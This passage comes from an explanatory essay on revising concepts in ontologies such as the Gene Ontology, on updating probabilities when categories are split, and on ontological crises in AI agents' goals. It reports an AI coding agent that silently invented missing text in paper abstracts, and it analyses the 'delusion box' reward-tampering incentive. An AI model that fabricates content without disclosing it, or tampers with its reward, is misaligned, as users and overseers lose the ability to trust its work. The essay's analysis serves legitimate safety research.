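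The bird models in *Measuring What Matters* provide some indirect evidence that this step matters. The automatically labeled concepts had familiar names, but replacing the models' values for them with the values people considered true made the models' answers much worse. Leakage presumably explains part of the drop.

Once people can apply the name, they have to label the training cases and retrain the model. Poor labels can waste that work. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, observe that methods relying on predefined concepts are ineffective when the concepts or their annotations are incomplete or low-quality.

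The builder can then give each patient another patient's value of r to check whether the new concept has replaced the residual. Before the repair, this would reduce the referral model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, because r contained the information about swelling. If it doesn't change the accuracy after the repair, the scheme no longer needs r for this task.

The best repair may also be more general than the candidate feature. In the robot scheme, for example, "pointy foot" would have been a better addition than another single shape. The model can't determine how general the repair should be if its training pictures never required the general concept. Somebody has to decide what the new category is for, as the Gene Ontology's editors did when they split the histone terms.

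### Drafting terms with language models

Language models can do some of the editors' work, such as researching a proposed term and writing its definition. Aleksander and colleagues describe an evaluation in which several curators assessed terms drafted by language models for the Gene Ontology and other ontologies. Some of the definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors.

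The histone terms show how easily this could happen. Suppose a language model defined "histone H3K36me3 reader activity" as "binding to a histone H3 that carries three methyl groups on lysine 36". The definition looks right because every reader does this, but erasers do it too, so curators who followed the definition would file the two together, as they had under the old binding terms.

That evaluation came before today's agents, which can look things up and check their own work. By late 2025, the Gene Ontology's editors had deployed an agent to help research and create terms, and were still evaluating how well it worked. The agent combines a language model with tools such as ROBOT, which checks an ontology's format and runs a reasoner on it.

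*Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent was part of the ontology's regular editing process by August 2026. However, its results concern a training workshop for curators, not the quality of the agent's edits. Christopher Mungall, one of the workshop's organisers, said in a 2026 talk, *Challenges with deploying agentic AI for biomedical data integration and curation*, that evaluators of such agents still rely heavily on informal assessment. He also thinks that AI tools have mostly targeted well-defined tasks such as extracting terms, while the most valuable work is reorganising ontologies, reconciling conflicting evidence and building consensus.

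*The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2025) reports that editors of the Cell Ontology, a catalogue of cell types, had accepted 73 sets of changes written by GitHub Copilot. Experts review all such changes as rigorously as human work. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) found that agents performed within the range of human curators at describing organisms' traits with ontology terms, though the best human still did better. The agents were also much faster and cheaper. But a curator can describe a trait correctly with existing terms without asking whether those terms draw the right distinctions.

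### What automatic checks can catch

Agents can still make mistakes that a simple program would catch. At the April 2026 workshop, 37 curators practised tasks such as adding paper abstracts to a table with Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming. Many noticed that the abstracts were plausible but not the real ones. Carbon, Moxon and colleagues found that the connection to the PubMed database had sometimes failed, and that the agent had then taken truncated abstracts from another source and filled in the rest without disclosing it.

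The organisers gave the agent tools for looking things up but, for simplicity, left out programs that check its output afterwards. They recommend using both. A program can compare an abstract with the original or confirm that a term's identifier exists, because neither check requires an understanding of biology.

Definitions are harder to check, but a program can test some of their consequences. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) describes a workflow that turns a language model's definition into axioms, checks that every entity in them exists, and adds them to a copy of the ontology. A reasoner then checks for problems, and the language model revises the definition before any curator sees it. This should save curators from reading many definitions with obvious faults. The workflow would probably not catch the faulty definition of a histone reader, because that definition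 doesn't contradict the rest of the ontology.

If the aim is to repair the ontology, the worse error is for a check to reject a correct proposal. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) studies agents that answer questions from a database and must try again if an ontology-based check flags their answer. It points out that the ontology itself may be wrong, and that a false alarm can lead an agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For example, the Gene Ontology once wrongly reserved a type of gene regulation for viruses. If an agent had correctly proposed annotating an *E. coli* protein with that term, the proposal would have failed the check. An agent instructed to revise its work until it passed would then have dropped the proposal. It would be safer for the agent to show a curator both the proposal and the rule it breaks.

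Past edits could be used to test more systematically whether agents can find such faults. The ai4curation project has set up copies of the Gene Ontology and three other ontologies for evaluating agents, and a tool that extracts test cases from editors' earlier changes. Scoring an agent by its agreement with those changes would reward it for repeating the editors' mistakes as well as their corrections. A harder test would give the agent the ontology from before the histone split and check whether it proposed the split without being asked. Even then, a later release might have been in its language model's training data, so a fair test would need corrections made after that data ended.

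## How should probabilities carry over when a category is split or added?

When editors split or add a category, any person or program with probabilities for the old categories needs probabilities for the new ones. Philosophers and decision theorists use the term "awareness growth" for cases where an agent starts to consider possibilities or distinctions it previously had no way to represent. The best-known rule for these cases keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. This is a reasonable default, but it fails when the new category changes what the old evidence means, as useful new categories often do.

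### Why ordinary updating gives no answer

Suppose a curator is unsure what a newly discovered protein mainly does. Her list has three categories that exclude one another: histone binding (0.3), transport (0.5) and signalling (0.2). When she learns some evidence E, the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalisation, gives each category X a new probability:

new P(X) = P(X and E) / P(E)

If an experiment rules out transport, histone binding rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and signalling to 0.4. The rule only moves probability among the categories on her list, so a category that isn't on it gets none. A category that starts at 0 also stays at 0, because P(X and E) is never greater than P(X).

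The list can grow by refinement or by expansion. In a refinement, one category becomes several, as when editors replaced the histone binding terms with terms for writers, readers and erasers. In an expansion, someone adds a possibility that lies outside all the old categories. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) illustrates both with someone who expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If she realises that the language could be easy or difficult, each of her four possibilities splits in two. If she realises that the film could be a drama, she gains two new possibilities, a French drama and a German drama.

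### Keeping the ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the same rule for both cases. If P is the probability before the list grows and P⁺ the probability afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In a refinement, the old categories still cover everything, so their probabilities still add up to 1. If the ratios between them also stay the same, each probability is unchanged. The curator's 0.3 for histone binding becomes the total for writer, reader and eraser. The rule doesn't determine how to divide that total, so she could assign 0.1 to each, or 0.05, 0.15 and 0.1.

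In an expansion, the old categories have to make room. If she adds "structural support" and gives it 0.1, the others shrink by a tenth:

| Category | Before | After the split | After the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histone binding | 0.3 | 0.3, shared among three | 0.27 |
| Transport | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Signalling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Structural support | Not listed | Not listed | 0.1 |

If she later rules out structural support, conditionalisation takes her straight back to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism".

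Karni and Vierø derive the rule from choices. They describe a possibility by the consequence that each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 possibilities. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. This is an expansion, because five of the possibilities are new. Discovering a third act instead raises the number to 2³ = 8, because each old possibility splits in two. Their main assumption for expansions is that a discovery doesn't change preferences between acts that differ only in the old possibilities.

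The assumption is plausible for simple bets. If the curator cares only about her average winnings, she should at first be indifferent between £20 if the protein binds histones and £30 if it is a signalling protein, since each bet is worth £6 on average. Neither bet pays anything if the protein turns out to be structural, so adding that category seems to give her no reason to change her mind. She will remain indifferent only if the ratio between the first two probabilities stays at 3 to 2.

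The theory doesn't predict how much probability the new category should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't predict an agent's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but the curator still has to get her 0.1 from outside the theory.

### When the new distinction is evidence

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can't be a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, the filmgoer realises that the language could be easy or difficult. She expects it to be easy because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she started with 0.5 each for a thriller and a comedy, and now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is difficult. Her probability for a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio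 of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to 1.5, yet she doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

Expansions can have the same effect. A man's partner tells him she will be working late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him. Compared with their just being warm friends, an affair now seems less likely than it did before he thought of the party.

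In the histone split, the curator's protein could easily resemble a known enzyme that removes methyl groups. When her only relevant category was "histone binding", she may have given this resemblance little weight. Once she has a category for erasers, the resemblance is evidence for one of the three successors, and therefore for the three combined. She might reasonably raise their total probability from 0.3 to 0.5.

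Defenders of the rule could say that the curator first adds the categories with the ratios intact and then revises her probabilities in a second step. Steele and Stefánsson reject this description because nothing seems to prompt the second step. But the curator has a reason to revise, because she can now assess the old evidence she has on file under a finer set of hypotheses. The two-step description is therefore reasonable here, but it doesn't make the rule a reliable guide to what her final probabilities should be.

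Another reply is that the filmgoer is only correcting sloppy reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have drawn her conclusion until it occurred to her that the language could be easy or difficult. In the affair example, they consider the reply that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the man has thought of the party, so the rule never applied. They call this ad hoc. If every new possibility changed the meaning of the old ones, the rule would never apply to anything.

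### The other tenant and the other tails

Steele and Stefánsson would keep the rule where the growth in awareness is irrelevant to how two old possibilities, A and B, compare. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, examines a formal version of this restriction from Steele and Stefánsson's earlier work. That version requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to stay the same if the new possibility excludes both, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio unchanged.

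Mahtani tests it on two cases. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give 0.5 to each of them. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, you are about to see the toss of a fair coin that you believe has a lion on its tails side. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 each time, sensible probabilities would be:

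| Case | First possibility | Second possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord, 0.4 | Bob, 0.4 | Other tenant, 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads, 0.5 | Tails with a lion, 0.3 | Tails with Stonehenge, 0.2 |

The unrestricted rule fails in both cases. In the shower case, it fixes the ratio of landlord to Bob and also the ratio of landlord to "a tenant", which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The restricted version handles the shower case correctly but fails in the coin case. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the ratio of heads to the lion would have to stay at 1 to 1. If Stonehenge is given a probability of 0.2, learning about the engraving would lower the probability of heads to 0.4, even though the coin is fair.

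The two cases have the same logical form, so no rule based on form alone can give the right answer in both. Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, while a close friend of Bob and his landlord would be astonished. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the cases show we need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for the probabilities.

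In a concept scheme, how an old probability should carry over depends on where it came from. If the curator's 0.3 is the measured share of similar proteins that bind histones, it is like the coin, and discovering a fourth kind of histone binder shouldn't change the total. If she got it by dividing her confidence among the candidates she could think of, it is more like the shower, and a new candidate may well raise it. Someone who has only the number 0.3 can't tell which case applies.

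### Starting again from the evidence

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew considers someone who knows nothing relevant to a friend's politics and assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of her being liberal, centrist or conservative. The person then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks the person may reasonably switch to 1/4 for each of the four positions, because they would have assigned those probabilities had they known of all four at the start. The probability that the friend is liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

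This is risky advice for an ontology, where the number of subcategories depends partly on the editors' interests. If the curator had started with three equal categories and editors then split histone binding into 200, equal shares would raise its probability from 1/3 to 200/202, or 99%. Pettigrew claims only that such a change is permissible, but even that seems too generous when the extra categories reflect how closely biologists have studied a subject.

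His more general remedy is better. He adapted six arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth and found that they no longer agree. Some impose no constraint, others constrain how an agent plans to respond but hardly how it actually responds, and two require it to keep its old probabilities when a category is split. He concludes that an agent has to keep to its old probabilities only as long as it still accepts them. If it would have chosen different starting probabilities had it known the longer list of categories, it can choose new ones and then update them on all its evidence. Beliefs that the new category doesn't affect can stay as they are.

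Several economists have also loosened the original rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) describes an agent with several candidate sets of probabilities and a degree of confidence in each. The agent applies the ratio rule within every set, but a discovery can also change which set it trusts most, so the agent may seem to an observer to break the rule.

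### Something not on the list

An agent can prepare for an expansion by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list". In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), the statistician Leonard Savage proposed this as a way to complete any list, though he admitted that the probability of particular data under "something else" would be vague. Barnard objected that a hypothesis must supply such probabilities to be useful. He asked how likely a penny is to land heads given "something else", and nobody could answer.

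*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) illustrates the problem with a food inspector who thinks that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If she considered only these two hypotheses and began by thinking them equally likely, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result was very unlikely under both hypotheses, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated.

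With a catch-all, she could have allowed for this before thinking of the strips. Suppose she had given "something else" a probability of 0.01 and divided the rest equally. Her conclusion would depend on how likely she took five positives to be under that hypothesis:

| Probability of five positives under "something else" | Resulting probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 32 | 66% |
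| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |

The 1 in 32 comes from treating every sequence of five results as equally likely, which is no better founded than the other two. The catch-all gives her a reason to look for another explanation, but she would largely be making up any exact figure for it.

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both the catch-all's starting probability and its likelihood (the probability it gives to the data) unspecified. The inspector can still compare the hypotheses she has stated, because the unknown quantities cancel out of the ratios of their probabilities. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she separates that hypothesis from the catch-all and works out how probable it makes the old results. That probability is 1, so if she gives contamination the same starting probability as a careless kitchen, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

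This also makes it easy to invent hypotheses that fit old data perfectly. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses the standard Bayesian guarantee that an agent's predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis. The paper offers a modified method that restores a version of this guarantee.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that critics exaggerate the difficulty of the catch-all. Suppose someone can think only of novels and poetry when a friend gives her a wrapped book. If the friend loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect something else, even though she can't describe it. de Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to assess, and treats every growth in awareness as a refinement, with expansions splitting the catch-all.

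This argument is convincing for the catch-all's starting probability, which an ontology's users could estimate from past releases by counting how often a protein ended up under a term that didn't exist when curators first examined it. It is less convincing for likelihoods, because we can know that lists are often incomplete without knowing what an unlisted kind of protein would look like in a particular experiment.

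Expecting a discovery can also affect present choices. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to agents that assign a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a value to whatever it may be. Stefánsson has argued in a talk that rationality constrains such expectations surprisingly strictly, even though it hardly constrains how agents respond once their awareness has grown. One possible constraint, which Pettigrew discusses, is that a current probability should be a weighted average of the later ones an agent might adopt. If the curator expects to give histone binding at least 0.4 however editors split it, she shouldn't give it 0.3 now.

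### What old records still support

The theory is clearest about stored data after a split. If the successors cover everything under the old term, a record of "histone binding" means "writer, reader or eraser" and nothing more specific. A model that predicts the new terms can still learn from such a record if its builders score the total:

error = −log(p_writer + p_reader + p_eraser)

A model that gives the three terms 0.1 each has the same error as one that gives them 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01. Old records can therefore help a model distinguish proteins that bind histones from those that don't, but they contain no labels for telling the three kinds apart. A reliable record that a protein does not bind histones is more useful, since it rules out all three terms.

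The curator can estimate the shares by re-examining a random sample of old records. If 100 records turn out to be 60 readers, 30 erasers and 10 writers, she can divide her 0.3 into 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03. She still won't know which category each remaining record belongs to. If she checks only the best-studied proteins, the shares may be wrong too.

After a category is added, old records need a different check, because annotators may have put its members under the nearest term then available. Suppose 1,000 records contain 300 histone binders, 500 transporters and 200 signalling proteins, and 100 of them are really structural. The ratio rule would take 30, 50 and 20 from the three groups. But if structural proteins look most like transporters, all 100 may be in that group, in which case the correct totals are 300, 400 and 200. If annotators could leave a protein unclassified, many of the structural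 ones may instead be among the proteins with no record.

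## What becomes of a goal stated in the old concepts?

When people state a goal in concepts that the agent later gives up, someone has to translate the goal into the new concepts. If a curator divides a probability badly among new categories, she can correct the error using later experiments. A badly translated goal is harder to correct, because the agent judges outcomes by that goal and will count the wrong ones as successes.

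### The ontological crisis

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's utility function, which scores how desirable each state of the world is, depends on temperature and therefore on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Atoms aren't basic in its new world model and may not appear in it at all, so the agent can no longer work out how desirable any state is. It needs a new version of the utility function before it can plan.

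A designer can avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that people build agents to change the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to make the changes.

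Ring and Orseau made this objection more precise in 2011 with the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work, where the maximum is 1. Then

value of using the box ≥ p

value of not using it ≤ r × p + (1 − p)

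If r is 0.6 and p is 0.8, the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.68. Exploring can bring p close to 1, and then the box is worth more than honest work for any r below 1. Designers may be able to remove this incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward process and describes design principles that remove it.

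Hibbard would instead define utility over a world model that the agent learns. In one of his examples, the agent scores a point whenever its action matches a variable in the environment that it can't observe and has to infer from its sensors. At each step, there is a 1% chance that the environment will depart from its usual pattern. The agent doesn't use the delusion box to fake its sensor readings, because that would make its guesses worse.

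However, the designers have to describe the target before they know what model the agent will learn. The description here, "the environment variable that is not observed", could fit several variables or none. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, but accepts that an agent may fail if nothing in its model matches. The match may also change as the agent keeps learning. Goals about the world therefore remove the attraction of the delusion box but bring back the ontological crisis.

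### Translating the utility function

The solution that de Blanc proposes is a map from the new world model to the old one. For each new state s, the map φ gives a probability to each old state t. The agent then scores a new state by averaging the old utilities:

new utility of s = Σ φ(t given s) × old utility of t, summed over t

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what their states are called. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones and should roughly undo φ.

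A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. Sensor readings are the same in both models, so they don't need translating back. The best φ and ψ minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. It is 0 if they match and infinite if the approximation rules out something that the model allows. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra ψ before A₀ and an extra φ before A₁. Those matrices have the wrong sizes to multiply, and the paper's explanation in words leaves them out.)

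In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end and everywhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, and took the best of ten runs. The table shows his φ, the resulting utilities and what the same map would do to a different goal.

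| New place | Matching old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The simulation behind this answer is rough, because the old model's four places can't exactly represent the new corridor's five. If the agent steps right from the middle of the new corridor, it will certainly reach place 4, but predicting the step through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% for place 5 and 14% for place 3.

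The right end is an easy goal to translate because both corridors have one and the sensor recognises it. If the goal had been old place 3, the agent would now go to place 4. That is correct if the programmers wanted the agent next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted it third from the left. In the old corridor, both descriptions refer to the same place. The map is built only from the structure of the models, so it can't reflect which description the programmers meant.

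### A diamond and a perfect fake

The method can also reverse a goal. Suppose a box holds either a real diamond or a perfect fake. The contents never change, and the sensor gives the same reading for both. The old utility is 1 for the diamond and 0 for the fake.

Even if the new model is identical to the old one, two maps between them fit perfectly. One matches each object with itself, and the other swaps the diamond and the fake. Both give the same predictions about actions and sensor readings, so both score 0, the best possible. But the second map gives the fake a utility of 1 and the diamond 0. The map the agent ends up with depends on where the hill climbing starts. The same is true for any two states that the agent enters, leaves and senses in the same way.

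Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 paper *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* implies that the goal is at fault. An agent can care about things it doesn't see, as a donor can care about someone her money saved on another continent, but Kosoy requires that some experiment could, at least in principle, provide evidence about the reward. Such rewards depend on what the agent would observe if it acted in various ways, so they apply to any world model and the crisis doesn't arise. She leaves open how to turn a goal stated in one particular model into such a reward, and sees no reason to expect the 2011 map to do it.

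This is a good answer if nothing could ever distinguish the two stones. But often the agent just lacks an instrument that a jeweller might have, and the person who asked for a diamond still wants a real one. Kosoy also acknowledges a difficulty with outcomes the agent won't be around to observe. For example, a bodyguard robot might have to destroy itself to save someone, and its reward should then depend on whether that person survives.

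The size of the map is another obstacle. A model that records 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million states, so a map between two such models has more than a trillion entries. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and hoped mainly to get others to work on the problem. In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it "highly premature" to look for specific algorithms when so many philosophical questions were open. The corridor example supports this view, since no algorithm could work out from the two models alone whether the programmers meant "third from the left".

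Translating features would need far fewer numbers than translating whole states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, which computes each old feature as a weighted sum of new ones. Suppose the old model counts carbon atoms, and the new one counts carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 separately. The old count is the sum of the three new ones, so a goal that gave one point per carbon atom now gives one point per atom of each isotope. The translation works only if the new features determine the old ones. It also doesn't settle whether the people who set the goal would want all three isotopes to count.

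### The diamond maximiser

That question comes from a thought experiment in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety. Programmers want an AI with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They choose diamond because its amount seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

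Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a diamond-making agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and in its model carbon is a basic type of object, type 6. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects with bonds to exactly four others. Then experiments reveal that atoms have parts. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would keep making diamonds. According to Arbital, this step is called "utility rebinding" and has no known formula.

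The agent in the example can't take this step, because it can't consider a universe of nuclei. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what the agent would do to our universe.

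Letting the agent consider universes of nuclei would not help if its utility function stayed the same. None of those universes contains a type-6 object, so they would all score 0 whatever the agent did. Its choices would depend entirely on the tiny remaining probability that carbon is basic.

Even if the programmers redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, they still have to decide whether they want to count carbon-14. It forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons, and half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Someone who wants a hard material for drill bits might accept it, but someone who wants diamonds to last forever would not. The old concept of carbon can't settle this, because the people who used it didn't know about neutrons.

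There are similar questions about how the atoms must be arranged. Neopentane is a gas at room temperature, but each of its molecules has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, so a fifth of its carbon atoms would count as diamond. The programmers could require a repeating crystal, but they would still have to decide whether to count a rare hexagonal form of carbon in which every atom has four carbon neighbours. These cases hardly matter to an ordinary buyer, but they matter for an agent that converts everything it can into whatever counts as diamond, because it would fill the universe with neopentane if that were the easiest way to make atoms that count.

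These decisions depend on values as well as facts. Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. Two people could agree on all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much its interests should count.

A commenter on the article argues that the problem arises only because the programmers in the example wrote a definition directly into one model of physics, which nobody would do in practice. If an agent instead learned from experience what a word refers to, the commenter argues, it could use the same process to work out what the word refers to under a new theory.

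Some current systems keep the goal separate from any one model. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 that stores its goal as a description in ordinary language. At each new level, it converts the description into yes-or-no requirements on the objects it finds there. This avoids the crude failure in which nothing matches the goal, but the agent still has to decide borderline cases when it converts the description. It can revise its goal after observing a reward, whereas a diamond maximiser gets no comparable signal that carbon-14 was the wrong choice.

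### Rescuing a utility function

A second article, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, proposes a default rule. If something you value, X, turns out to consist of Y, you should value Y as you valued X. Suppose people value warmth for its own sake, and physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that these people value the motion, and so go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter, rather than decide that warmth doesn't really exist and that they have nothing left to value.

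Logic alone doesn't require this. The article concedes that an agent that stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent, so it appeals instead to what an undecided person would find sensible. Programmers can't rely on an artificial agent to share that intuition, so they would have to build the rule in.

The rule is less clear when X turns out to be several things. If people had valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chili peppers, they could value both underlying phenomena or decide they had only ever cared about one.

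Treating the parts alike can even defeat a goal's purpose. Suppose a drug company wants to weaken the effect of a methyl tag on histones, and tells a system to find molecules that block "methylated histone binding". Editors then split that term. Blocking the proteins that read the tag should weaken its effect, but blocking those that erase it leaves more tags in place and may strengthen the effect. Under the default rule, both kinds of molecule would count as successes.

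Sometimes the thing a goal refers to doesn't exist. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who believed that caloric was what made warmth good could look for the closest thing in modern physics, which might be electricity. The article suggests a better option, which is to "rewind" to the feelings about warmth that the person had before adopting the mistaken theory, and apply those feelings to the new theory.

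To rewind, an agent needs to know why it has the goal. If doctors told a system only to keep osteoarthritis grades low, it has nothing to go back to once they abandon the grading scheme. If they had also recorded that they wanted less pain and easier movement for patients, the system could pursue those directly.

Some goals can't be adapted to the new concepts. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, Pärnpuu (2016) gives the example of asking a system to find a sister who doesn't exist. Once the system discovers this, it would be absurd for it to look for the most similar woman instead.

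### When a feature comes apart

A goal can also break down while the agent's physics stays the same. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea of model splintering. He explains in an interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 18, 2022) that it happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down.

Suppose programmers train a robot to collect diamonds, using only mined diamonds and beach pebbles. The robot could learn to reward itself for any of three features, because in training they always occur together:

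| Stone | Sparkles | Carbon crystal | Came from a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pebbles in training | No | No | No |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cubic zirconia | Yes | No | No |

All three rewards work equally well on the training stones, but they differ on the last two. "Diamond" has split into three concepts that the training never distinguished.

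Armstrong's formal version uses a function q that matches each situation in the new model with the old situation it refines. If R is the old reward, a new reward R* is faithful to it when

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation e that the old model covered. The reward splinters if two simple, faithful versions disagree about situations that the old model didn't cover. Without the word "simple", almost any new situation would splinter any reward, because someone could always invent a version that makes an exception for one particular stone. Armstrong doesn't fix how simple a version must be or how much disagreement matters, so splintering is a matter of degree.

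Learning more about the world doesn't necessarily cause splintering. If the robot discovers that diamonds conduct heat well, it adds a feature to its model but has no new reason to be unsure which stones to collect. The goal becomes unclear when the robot finds stones that have some of a diamond's features but not others.

### Revisions that leave a goal alone

Many revisions do no harm to a goal. Armstrong pointed out to AXRP that earlier physics survived the loss of the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. A radio operator who wanted to reach a ship could still want the same thing after physicists gave up the ether. Pärnpuu argues that the ontological crisis is a family of problems, some easy and some very hard. A change in how finely a model divides the world raises different questions from a change in the situation or culture in which someone pursues the goal.

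An agent can safely keep its old utilities, scoring each new state as it would have scored the old state that q matches it with, if two conditions hold:

- **Coverage.** Every state that the agent might bring about corresponds to a definite state in the old model.
- **Indifference.** If two new states correspond to the same old state, the people who set the goal consider them equally good.

The radio operator's goal meets both conditions. A goal of making the ether vibrate would fail the first condition. The goal of healing injured limbs meets both when editors split "limb" into upper and lower limbs, as long as the people who set the goal care equally about arms and legs. The drug company's goal fails the second condition, because the old term covered both the molecules that help and those that do the opposite.

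Whether the conditions hold also depends on what the agent can do. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, and natural diamonds are so old that they contain almost none. A jeweller therefore never has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. An agent that could make diamonds from any isotope would have to decide, even though it believed the same physics as the jeweller. The reply is strongest for agents that choose among familiar outcomes, and weakest for powerful agents that can create outcomes nobody had in mind when stating the goal.

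People can also repair a goal by hand if the agent's world model changes slowly enough. In 2016, Pärnpuu thought this was why the problem was not yet a practical one. Arbital suggests that programmers might be able to make such repairs if they can read each update, or if routine updates leave some levels of the model intact. But it predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Even if the programmers could read that update and it left some levels intact, they might still be unable to find the diamonds in the model.

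## Can a human concept be found again in a different model of the world?

Programmers who want to find diamonds in an agent's new model first need to know what "diamond" referred to in the old one. Philosophers of language studied the same problem in the 1970s, when they asked what scientific words refer to after a theory changes. Their work suggests that a word can keep its reference while beliefs about the thing change completely, but also that some words referred to two things at once. More recently, researchers have used mathematics to study when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. The results are encouraging for concepts like temperature, which many parts of the world reflect, and less so for some things people value.

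### What the old word referred to

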